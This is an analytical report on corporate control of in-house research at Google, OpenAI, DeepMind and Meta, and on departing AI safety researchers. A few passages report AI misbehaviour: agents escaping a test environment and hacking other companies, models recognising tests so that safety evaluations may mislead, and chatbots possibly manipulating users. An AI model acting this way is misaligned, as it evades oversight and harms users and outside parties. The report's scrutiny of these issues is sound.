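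Dean explained the decision in a 3 December email to staff, which Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces. He said the authors had shared the paper only a day before the deadline, when Google required two weeks, and had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased.

The complaint about timing is weak. Dean acknowledged in his email that somebody had approved the paper for submission. Google employees who defended Gebru said that most internal reviews took place just before the deadline and that 41% took place after it.

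Dean had a better case on the content. He later complained that the paper cited environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred". He was probably right, because the published version repeats the 2019 carbon estimate that Google's researchers later cut by a factor of 88. But they published that correction after the paper came out, so the conference's reviewers could not have used it. Researchers would also normally correct a wrong figure rather than withdraw the paper.

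The draft already cited some work on smaller models and on measuring bias, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). Bender said she was open to adding more. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

The conference accepted the paper and published it in March 2021. The paper names four authors, none of whom lists Google as an employer. One is "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether". Mitchell said through a lawyer that the company had ordered the removal of her name, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). Google therefore kept readers from seeing that its own staff had helped to make the argument, although the argument itself was published. Counts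 of papers by employer, like those discussed earlier, would not include this one under Google.

It is still unclear who decided against the paper, or why. A Google employee told Simonite that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising, which supports a commercial explanation. Others suspected that rival Google teams also working on responsible AI resented an intrusion on their subject. Both explanations rest on people's impressions rather than on documents from the decision-makers.

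### Did Gebru resign?

The emails show that on 1 December Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and agreed to a more open process in future. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team had had time to prepare. Later accounts often simplify this, saying that Google fired her for refusing to withdraw the paper.

The same day, she wrote to an internal mailing list for women in Google Brain, the company's AI laboratory. She described the order to withdraw the paper, accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices", and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because it made no difference.

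Kacholia replied on 2 December. Heavy's *A Top Google AI Researcher Says She Was Fired Because of Email* quotes the message as Gebru posted it. Kacholia rejected two of the conditions and said that Google respected Gebru's decision to leave and was "accepting your resignation immediately". She said Google would not wait because parts of Gebru's email to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

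Dean told staff that Gebru had resigned. Gebru said she had not, and that she had planned to discuss her conditions after her holiday. In both accounts, she had said she would leave if Google refused her conditions but had not fixed a date. The emails Platformer published do not include the one containing the conditions, so its exact wording is uncertain. Mitchell, who had received it, said it didn't mention resignation, according to the technology news site TNW.

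Vice adds that under California law, an employer who ends a job as soon as a worker gives notice of a later departure has fired the worker. Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving, but Google decided when she left and cut off her access while she was away, so "dismissed" is the more accurate word.

Google's reason for dismissing her is harder to establish. Kacholia's message cites the email to the mailing list, not the paper. Gebru initially gave the same cause (Kahn, 2020, *Google ethics researcher’s departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*), though she has also blamed racism, sexism and censorship. Gebru had clashed with managers before, over the treatment of women at Google. The order to withdraw the paper led to both of her emails, but we can't tell whether she would have kept her job if she had sent only the first. The case is strong evidence that Google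 tried to stop its staff from putting their names to a critical paper, and weaker evidence that it fires people for their findings.

Mitchell's dismissal had less to do with publication. She used a program to search her work email for notes on alleged discrimination, according to Simonite's sources. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. In a statement to Axios, quoted in *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company accused her of breaking its code of conduct and security rules, including by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. Both statements may be true. Outsiders can't check which files she took, or whether Google would have fired an employee who had caused it less trouble for taking them.

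### Softer words at Google

Three other Google papers provide better evidence of editing, because reporters saw drafts and internal messages. Reuters described the papers in its December 2020 report on the "sensitive topics" review, which employees said had begun that June. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper went through the review.

One paper was about systems that recommend content, such as YouTube's. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but said they did not have to hide from real challenges. The draft had listed concerns that such systems could spread disinformation, treat people unfairly and increase political polarisation. The published version says the systems can promote accurate information, fairness and varied content. The authors also removed every reference to Google's products. The published paper did not credit its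 Google researchers, and Reuters could not determine why.

This changed the meaning as well as the tone, because it replaced a warning about what recommendation systems might do with a statement of the good they could do. The published sentence may still be true, since the same technology can have both risks and benefits, but a reader could not have learned from it that the authors had been worried.

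A second paper, on understanding foreign languages, originally mentioned errors by Google Translate. A source told Reuters that the authors softened the mention at reviewers' request. In the published paper, the authors say in one sentence that they used Google Translate and in another that they corrected inaccurate translations, so a careful reader could still infer that Google Translate made errors.

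The third paper showed that people could get a language model to reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material. Authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it, and the authors removed passages on possible breaches of copyright and European privacy law.

One of the authors, Nicholas Carlini, described the edits in an email to hundreds of colleagues on 8 February 2021. BusinessLIVE reports that he said lawyers had made the authors change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and delete references to Google's technology and the finding about copyrighted content. Carlini called this "very much Big Brother stepping in". Google denied trying to control the paper's tone and said its lawyers had corrected legal terms the authors had used inaccurately.

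Google's explanation fits some of the edits. "Breach", another word Carlini said the lawyers removed, has a legal meaning, and computer scientists may well misuse it. But "concerns" is not a legal term, and replacing it with "considerations" makes the sentence vaguer without making it more accurate. The paper kept its main finding, and an expert who read the method would have understood the danger. The edits mattered more for readers such as legislators, who rely on authors to tell them how worried to be.

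Dean said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Reporters found three edited papers, which would be under 2% of that total, but there may have been more. Readers can't tell from the absence of leaks whether the other papers were edited in similar ways.

At a staff meeting on the day Google fired Mitchell, Dean said the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing" and that he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify it. Managers promised a questionnaire by midyear to assess each project's risks, and said most papers would need no extra vetting. Ghahramani told staff they needed to be comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research.

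Dean later promised firmer guidance on the company's research priorities. A Google source told Simonite that this meant lawyers and product teams would be more involved when a project touched on sensitive or commercial subjects. The new process may have been easier to understand, but it gave more influence to people with an interest in the result. It did not affect most papers, but that is not very reassuring if the affected papers are the ones that criticise important products.

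### A board member's paper at OpenAI

OpenAI's first well-known dispute over a paper involved a board member, Helen Toner, rather than an employee. Toner also worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In October 2023, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner published *Decoding Intentions*, about how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. They argued that a promise is more convincing when whoever makes it has to give something up to make it or would lose something by breaking it. In one example, they argued that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had encouraged rivals to cut corners, and gave Anthropic credit for delaying its own chatbot, Claude.

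Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to Toner about the paper and described their conversation in an email to colleagues, which the New York Times reported that November. He considered the paper damaging, especially while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and wrote that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as an academic work about the difficulty of judging what AI developers intend.

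On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. In a podcast the following May, she said that after the paper came out, Altman had lied to other board members to try to remove her. A person familiar with Altman's view had earlier told The New Yorker that he had been clumsy in trying to remove a board member but had not tried to manipulate the board. Toner also said the board had been seriously discussing his dismissal before the alleged lies, so the paper was not the sole cause.

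OpenAI's board governed a charity with a stated duty to humanity, and part of its job was to supervise Altman. His complaint would not have been unreasonable at an ordinary company, whose directors rarely criticise it in print. OpenAI never had the power to review Toner's paper, which appeared unchanged and remains available. The dispute therefore shows how Altman reacted to published criticism, but not how the company treats papers by its own researchers.

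### OpenAI's economists

The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) gives this account, based on a WIRED report from that December. Unnamed sources told WIRED that at least one other member of the team had left, and that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had also complained of limits on publishing when he left in 2024.

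After Cunningham's departure, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that he didn't want to avoid difficult subjects. He argued that OpenAI was both a research institution and the leading company putting AI into the world, so people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes". He may have meant that researchers should propose solutions along with bad news, or that they should publish less bad news.

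OpenAI spokesperson Rob Friedlander denied that the company suppressed research. He said the team's work was rigorous and had expanded since OpenAI hired its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs and became known for political damage control.

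If that is right, the executive responsible for defending OpenAI in public also oversees the team that measures its effect on jobs, which is a conflict of interest. But neither eWeek nor Gizmodo names a study that OpenAI blocked or changed, so the charge of suppression rests on Cunningham's message and anonymous sources.

The team's publications don't settle the dispute. In the month he left, Cunningham and his colleagues published *How People Use ChatGPT*, a large study which found that roughly 70% of consumer messages had nothing to do with work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, now employs Cunningham, and its *Tom Cunningham* lists research on this subject among his work at OpenAI. The study was serious research on how people use the product, but it did not measure job losses.

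In December 2025 the team reported that AI saved workers 40 to 60 minutes a day. That figure came from workers' own estimates, which can be badly wrong. In an experiment METR published earlier that year, 16 experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the experiment is still a reason to be wary of people's estimates of how much time they have saved.

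Other OpenAI researchers have published results that could alarm workers. A 2023 paper, *GPTs are GPTs*, estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. In September 2025 the company released GDPval, a test that compares AI models with professionals in 44 occupations. Experts judged the work of the best model, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to be as good as or better than the professional's in nearly half the tasks.

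So OpenAI publishes unwelcome comparisons and research on jobs. But both papers were about what AI could do, and evidence that a model can do professional work also helps to sell it. A study counting people who lost their jobs because of ChatGPT would better test whether the company publishes bad news.

### Delays at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper's sources included seven current and former scientists, according to TNW's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some papers fell under the six-month embargo described earlier, and ITdaily says that researchers could not publish certain others at all. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes the change as a move away from the laboratory's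 tradition of open research.

The company had an obvious commercial reason to limit what its researchers published. In 2017 Google researchers published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all modern language models, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. A person close to DeepMind gave the Financial Times another reason, which was that researchers had been frustrated by spending time on papers the company would not approve, and telling them the rules earlier would prevent this. The same person said that DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year.

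Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others. Secrecy about methods doesn't explain this, because such a comparison would teach a rival little about how to build a model. If the account is accurate, DeepMind published selectively.

The Financial Times reported that DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models because managers feared that publishing it would look like retaliation. This suggests that DeepMind wanted to avoid a public quarrel as well as protect its own reputation. The person close to the laboratory denied that DeepMind blocked papers about security flaws, and said it gave affected companies time to fix the flaws before publishing.

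All of this evidence comes from people's accounts, since no reporter has published the rules or a rejected paper. The reports also don't show that the embargo covers safety research in general. The day after the Financial Times story, DeepMind released a 145-page paper on how to prevent advanced AI from causing severe harm. But that paper set out a plan, which a company would approve more easily than a finding that its current model was less safe than a competitor's.

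A six-month delay can also matter more in AI than in most sciences. Developers often replace their models within that time, so a delayed warning about a fault may reach users after they have stopped using the faulty model. The same delay in publishing a new training method would slow outside researchers but would probably harm no one.

### Meta's research on children and on leaving Facebook

The Meta employees who went to Congress in September 2025 made more specific claims than the critics of OpenAI or DeepMind. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. According to the Washington Post, Sattizahn said his manager ordered the recording and written notes deleted.

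The Post also described advice that Meta gave its researchers after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research on Instagram and teenagers in 2021. The advice was that researchers on sensitive topics could write up their findings more vaguely or involve lawyers, which might let the company keep their communications out of court.

Meta said its accusers had combined a few examples to support a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, at its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. It also pointed out that privacy laws require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

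Privacy could explain why Meta deleted a recording, but not why researchers couldn't keep an anonymous note that a family had reported such an incident, if that is what happened. The number of studies Meta approved also isn't very informative unless we know how many proposals it rejected and how many results it published. But the account of the deletion comes mainly from Sattizahn, and the public has not seen all the documents that he and his colleagues gave to Congress.

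In November 2025, American school districts suing Meta filed a brief that describes Project Mercury, a 2020 experiment that Meta ran with the survey company Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the brief, Meta then ended the project and blamed the results on negative media coverage, which it thought had influenced the participants. One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that staying silent would resemble how tobacco companies had handled their research on cigarettes.

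Andy Stone, a spokesperson for Meta, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. In his view, it showed only that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they left.

That is a reasonable scientific objection. Participants know whether they have stopped using Facebook, so their expectations can affect how they say they feel. But every experiment of this kind has the same problem, including the one from Meta's election project described earlier. The academics on that project could publish their unwelcome result, while Meta alone decided whether to publish Project Mercury's, and it didn't. The election experiment was also longer and probably better designed, so the right to publish may not be the only reason one result was published and the other wasn't.

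Researchers probably lost little knowledge when Meta ended Project Mercury, since economists had already published a similar result from a 2018 experiment. The brief comes from people suing Meta, who naturally chose the most damaging messages. It is good evidence that some employees thought the finding was valid, but weaker evidence of why managers stopped the work.

In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta could not use attorney–client privilege to withhold certain documents in the city's lawsuit over harm to young users. She found reason to believe that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or alter findings to limit the company's legal liability. The ruling concerned access to evidence and required less proof than a verdict would. Meta said the discussions were routine and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings.

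In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. The same week, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case about a young woman who had become addicted to their products. Meta disagreed with both verdicts. The juries decided whether Meta had broken consumer law and whether its products had harmed a user, so the verdicts don't establish that Meta suppressed research.

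### Blocking, delaying, rewording and never commissioning

People often call all these practices censorship, but they affect readers differently and leave different evidence.

| What the company does | Clearest example | Evidence | Still unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks work | Google's order to withdraw "Stochastic Parrots"; Meta's end to Project Mercury | Emails and court filings | The managers' reasons |
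| Delays it | Google DeepMind's six-month embargo | Accounts from current and former staff | Whether the embargo holds back warnings about safety |
| Rewords it | Google's edits to the paper on recommendations | A draft, internal messages and the published paper | How common such edits are |
| Never commissions it | Meta lawyers' reported advice not to collect certain data | Statements by employees | Which studies researchers would have done |

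The evidence is strongest for rewording, because anyone who obtains a draft can compare it with the published paper. Blocking is harder to prove, since a company can stop a study for several reasons at once. Google's order didn't stop the paper, probably in part because Bender, a co-author, didn't work there. Google could remove its own employees from the paper, but it had no authority over a tenured university professor. DeNoble and his colleague at Philip Morris had no outside co-author, and their nicotine paper never appeared.

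There is little direct evidence of studies that companies never commissioned, though Mitchell's career provides some. In *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony to the US Senate, Mitchell (2024) said she was first "permitted" to study how AI connects to public policy when she joined the start-up Hugging Face. She had worked at Microsoft and Google before that, but she doesn't say in the testimony which of them had stopped her or whether she had proposed a particular study.

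It does describe how a company can discourage such research without forbidding it. Google gave people promotions and raises for launching products, but nobody earned a promotion for preventing bad press. Mitchell's team got around this by turning its ideas into something Google could launch. It developed model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people, and Google's cloud business adopted them. Ideas that a team could not turn into a product would have been harder to pursue.

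Companies also have good reasons to review papers. Carlini's paper showed how to extract personal data from a language model, so he and his co-authors had to avoid exposing the people concerned. A paper on a security flaw can help attackers if it comes out before the developer has fixed the flaw. A report on whether a model can help make a biological weapon may have to leave out the details that would be most useful for making one. Lawyers can properly object when a researcher wrongly states that a product breaks the law. A university would also expect its staff to deal with most of these problems.

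These reasons justify only certain changes. Researchers can usually protect privacy by removing identifying details, and a delay for security can end once the developer has fixed the flaw. Commercial secrecy can justify withholding a method, but it is a poor reason to withhold the fact that a product failed a test. A company that reviews papers for these purposes should treat flattering and embarrassing results alike. Carlini called the edits to his paper "negative-to-neutral" swaps, and nobody has reported Google's lawyers asking an author to make positive wording more neutral.

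Outsiders can rarely apply this test, because they see neither the drafts nor the reviewers' comments. At Google, even Gebru had trouble finding out what the objections to her paper were. The company told Simonite that managers had been guarded with her because they feared she would spread their comments inside the company. That may explain their caution, but without the comments she could not correct the paper, and nobody else could judge whether the objections were scientific.

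## What departing researchers have said, and how much it proves

Since 2024 several researchers have left OpenAI and Anthropic and publicly explained why. Most complained that safety work came second to products, or objected to where the companies were heading. Few complained about how the companies handled research findings, and none of the nine in the table below is known to have named a finding that an employer hid or changed. Their statements are therefore better evidence about companies' priorities than about the accuracy of published research.

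Several of them refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

| Left | Person | Role | Stated reason | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher, OpenAI | Had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it neared AGI | Founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts |
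| May 2024 | Jan Leike | Co-leader of the Superalignment safety team, OpenAI | Products had taken priority over safety | Joined Anthropic within two weeks |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Senior adviser on AGI readiness, OpenAI | Wanted more freedom to publish and more independence | Founded AVERI, which works on independent audits |
| November 2024 | Rosie Campbell | Policy researcher, OpenAI | Brundage's exit and the closure of their team | Joined Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies AI welfare |
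| November 2024 (announced January 2025) | Steven Adler | Safety researcher, OpenAI | Thought the race to AGI too risky | Independent research and writing |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig | Researcher, OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | Left the industry |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Head of Safeguards Research, Anthropic | Found it hard to let values govern actions | Planned to study poetry |
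| July 2026 | Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist and former head of mission alignment, OpenAI | No single incident | Planned to work on safe AI outside the major companies |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Built capabilities at OpenAI, then Anthropic | Thought both companies were racing recklessly towards self-improving AI | Hoped to explain AI's likely effects to the public |

Eight of the nine worked on safety, ethics or policy. The ninth, Coxon, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He could judge how fast the models were improving, but he had no special knowledge of how Anthropic reviewed safety papers.

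Coxon's announcement still reached far more people than most. A copy of the post in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026) shows 169 million views and a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could be so sure after "six weeks on the job". Coxon had actually spent four months at Anthropic and about three years at the two companies together. But Bremmer was partly right, because the most famous departure is one of the least informative about in-house research.

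Coxon made one remark that bears on the credibility of companies' safety research. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he says that models recognising a test has become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A developer's safety test may therefore show only how a model behaves when it recognises that it is being tested. This problem also weakens outsiders' tests, and companies had already published research on it.

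### Brundage's account of working inside

Miles Brundage gave the fullest account of how the job affected his research. He had spent more than six years at OpenAI, where his teams started the programme for letting outsiders probe models for faults and led the work on the company's first system cards. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, published in October 2024, he gave three reasons for leaving and said he couldn't easily rank them.

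One reason he gave for leaving was that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its staff's work from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important. He hadn't always agreed with the company's position on review, but he thought it reasonable for companies to set some limits and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules. For him, though, "the constraints have become too much".

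He also wanted to be less biased. He had tried to be impartial, but it is hard to judge an organisation fairly while working with its people every day, and he wrote, "I'm sure there has been some bias". He thought the public was right to question policy ideas from people with a financial interest. His admission of bias is unusual, since people in the mock-lawsuit experiments thought they were immune to it.

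His third reason was that he had already told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought they needed to do.

Brundage expected people to believe him more once he had left, since they often dismiss industry warnings about fast progress as hype. But he would lose access to some information about the newest models. He also said that policy research is more likely than safety and security research to be better done outside companies, a distinction that later accounts tend to omit. The distinction seems right, because a policy paper may recommend rules for its author's own employer, while a paper on how to read a model's internal workings usually doesn't.

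He praised his colleagues and advised most people to take a job at OpenAI if they could. Since he wasn't trying to damage the company, his complaint about publishing is easier to believe, though someone who wants to stay on good terms may understate a problem. He didn't name a paper that OpenAI had blocked or say that any published finding was wrong.

Other people read more into Brundage's exit than he had written. Obsolete's *End of an Era* called it "yet another sign that OpenAI, as we knew it, is dead". He did write that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, but added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

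### The agreements that kept former staff quiet

Someone who leaves a company without criticising it may be content or may have promised not to criticise it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement that had no end date and forbade them to reveal that it existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. He has said the shares were worth about 85% of his family's wealth and that he expected to lose them. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) reports that he kept them in the end. The article is a Chinese account of interviews with eight former OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind staff that New York Magazine published in October 2026.

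The news site Vox revealed OpenAI's terms in May 2024. Sam Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested shares. He may have signed them without noticing the clause, but staff still had to decide whether to sign without knowing that OpenAI wouldn't use that power. Within days the company dropped the clause and released former employees from their promises, except where OpenAI had made the same promise in return.

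Like OpenAI, Anthropic put non-disparagement clauses in some of its severance agreements. A co-founder acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce the clauses against people raising safety concerns.

So we can learn almost nothing from the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024. Silence since then is a little more informative, but OpenAI gave up only the ban on criticism. Former staff must still keep confidential information secret, except where whistleblower laws protect them. A researcher may now say that OpenAI is careless, but could still get into trouble for describing an unpublished study. It is therefore not very reassuring that no one in the table has described such a study.

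In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a right to warn the public. Their letter argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have little obligation to share what they know (Burga 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

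### Why a costly warning can still mislead

Leaving a frontier developer is expensive, and few people would give up that much money for a belief they don't hold. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly. Others gave up less. Axios points out that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and presumably kept what they had earned.

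Giving up pay to leave a company is evidence that a researcher is sincere, but it is much weaker evidence that they are right, particularly about a forecast. Coxon feared what the next models might do, and forgone pay doesn't make that easier to check. Gizmodo noted that he hadn't claimed to be revealing secrets.

We also hear mostly from people who left. Suppose a careful company and a careless one each employ 500 researchers, and 2% at the careful company and 6% at the careless one conclude that their employer is reckless. If they all resign and say why, the careful company produces ten alarming resignations and the careless one thirty. A reader who has seen five or six in the news can't tell which kind of company they came from.

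One of the few useful figures comes from Kokotajlo, who told Fortune (2024) in August 2024 that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained. Losing nearly half such a group is a lot, even in an industry where people change jobs often. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Google lost two of its best-known researchers in a single month, one to OpenAI and one to Anthropic. But Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI, and his count doesn't show why each person left.

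We also can't assume that the people who stayed are content. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that people at the company believe AI could kill everyone. Huxiu reports that he put the chance of this happening in the next ten years above 10%. Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed, though they largely agreed about the danger.

Several departing researchers had something to gain from criticising their former employers. Leike went to Anthropic, a competitor that presents itself as the more careful company. Kokotajlo's organisation attracts more interest if people fear AI, and Brundage's exists because he thinks companies shouldn't assess their own work. Their beliefs probably led them to these jobs rather than the reverse, but the jobs give them secondary interests too. Sharma had the least to gain, since, according to Doyle, he said he would study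 for a poetry degree. He was also the least specific, warning in a letter quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) that "the world is in peril" without saying what Anthropic had done wrong.

### What they complained about

Complaints that a company suppressed findings bear directly on whether its research can be trusted, but there are few of them. The closest are Brundage's remarks on publishing, the general claim in the June 2024 letter, and the farewell message from the OpenAI economist Tom Cunningham described in the previous section. According to Huxiu, Jeff Wu, who spent six years at OpenAI and then worked at Anthropic, told New York Magazine that OpenAI stressed the benefits of AI and so needed to play down the most extreme risks to some degree, while Anthropic stressed the risks and needed to believe that its competitors were evil. Wu was describing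 how the companies justify themselves, not how they edit papers, but if he is right, researchers at the two companies would feel pressure in different directions.

Neglect of safety work is a more common complaint. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Fortune (2024) reported that the company dissolved the team as he left. OpenAI closed Brundage's team that October and, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, broke up Achiam's team of seven in early 2026. Outsiders can verify closures more easily than someone's impression of a culture, but they can't easily tell how much work stopped, because OpenAI moved the staff to other teams.

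Kokotajlo told New York Magazine that OpenAI's leaders were good at listening to everyone and saying they agreed, but then did nothing. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) quotes his view that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough" and says he blamed the sprint from one launch to the next. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

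A hurried report can be honest and accurate. But a team without enough time or computing power will run fewer and smaller tests, which makes reassuring results more likely even if nobody alters the report.

Most of the remaining complaints were about strategy. Adler and Coxon objected to the race itself, and Hitzig to advertising. Some of New York Magazine's eight interviewees objected to military work, and at least one thought research on job losses could be done better outside a company. Huxiu interprets the interviews as showing that these people knew about the dangers before they joined but later lost trust in the companies' leaders. Altman has a simpler explanation for why safety staff leave OpenAI. The Decoder quotes him as saying that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work.

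A company can pursue a reckless strategy and still publish honest research, so these disagreements are weak evidence about its papers. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expected the pressure to lead it to do so. Hitzig's objection comes closest to being about research. CNN (2026) quotes her warning that ChatGPT could manipulate users in ways "we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent". Her warning is consistent with the shortage of published work on how chatbots affect their users, and she had seen OpenAI's research from the inside.

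### Speaking without leaving

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development. It came a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 a few days later. OpenAI employees accounted for 394 of them. Two years earlier, four people then working at OpenAI had signed the letter on the right to warn, all anonymously.

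The comparison is less flattering to the companies than it looks, because the 2026 letter asked for something their leaders wanted or could accept. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world might at some point need to pace AI. Signing a letter that the boss has signed takes little courage, and it shows that staff can express alarm about AI in general, but not that they can criticise their employer's research.

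An earlier letter from 2026 is a better test. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees urged the two companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time, so the signers were opposing a possible deal. They could speak freely but had limited influence. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI staff raised concerns about its Pentagon contracts, Altman told them they didn't get to weigh in on particular military strikes.

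Staff have had more success on politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, attributes this kind of influence to the scarcity of top researchers, whom companies compete for and can't risk losing. If so, scarcity protects famous scientists much better than it does a junior member of a fairness team.

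Curi also reports that at the start of October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, during the investigation of the hacking, and Balesni had also worked on it. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three alleged that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders. OpenAI denied this.

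In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they had followed the working norms at a time when OpenAI was still drawing up its rules for the investigation. They denied leaking a story about new model designs to the press. Wang said she had accidentally opened a sensitive email in an executive's inbox and reported it within minutes. She said she had already asked the company to remove her access to the inbox.

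Outsiders can't tell who is right because they have seen only the two sides' accounts. A company has to protect secrets, and people it has fired have reason to describe their own conduct favorably. But the effect on colleagues doesn't depend on who is right. The three wrote that if conduct considered normal one month can justify dismissal the next, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". A researcher who isn't sure may stop talking to outside experts without anyone hearing of it.

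They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to back out of its promise to let in independent evaluators. The company didn't do so immediately. In November it announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

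## How the public and experts judge company research

Company research gets more attention than independent research, but people don't necessarily trust it more. In one experiment, doctors rated drug trials lower because a company had paid for them, but in other experiments they took little notice of the funding. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI companies' safety research, so most of the evidence on how readers judge it is indirect.

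### Attention and trust

Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that, in leading journals, papers about social media by authors with industry ties get about twice as much attention as independent ones. The gap appears in citations, news stories, social media posts, policy documents and Wikipedia. Similarly, *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) found that AI papers with a company author received significantly more citations than academic papers and considerably more attention online. According to Gnewuch and Ruas, 12% of company-funded papers at leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022 reached a high citation rate, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none.

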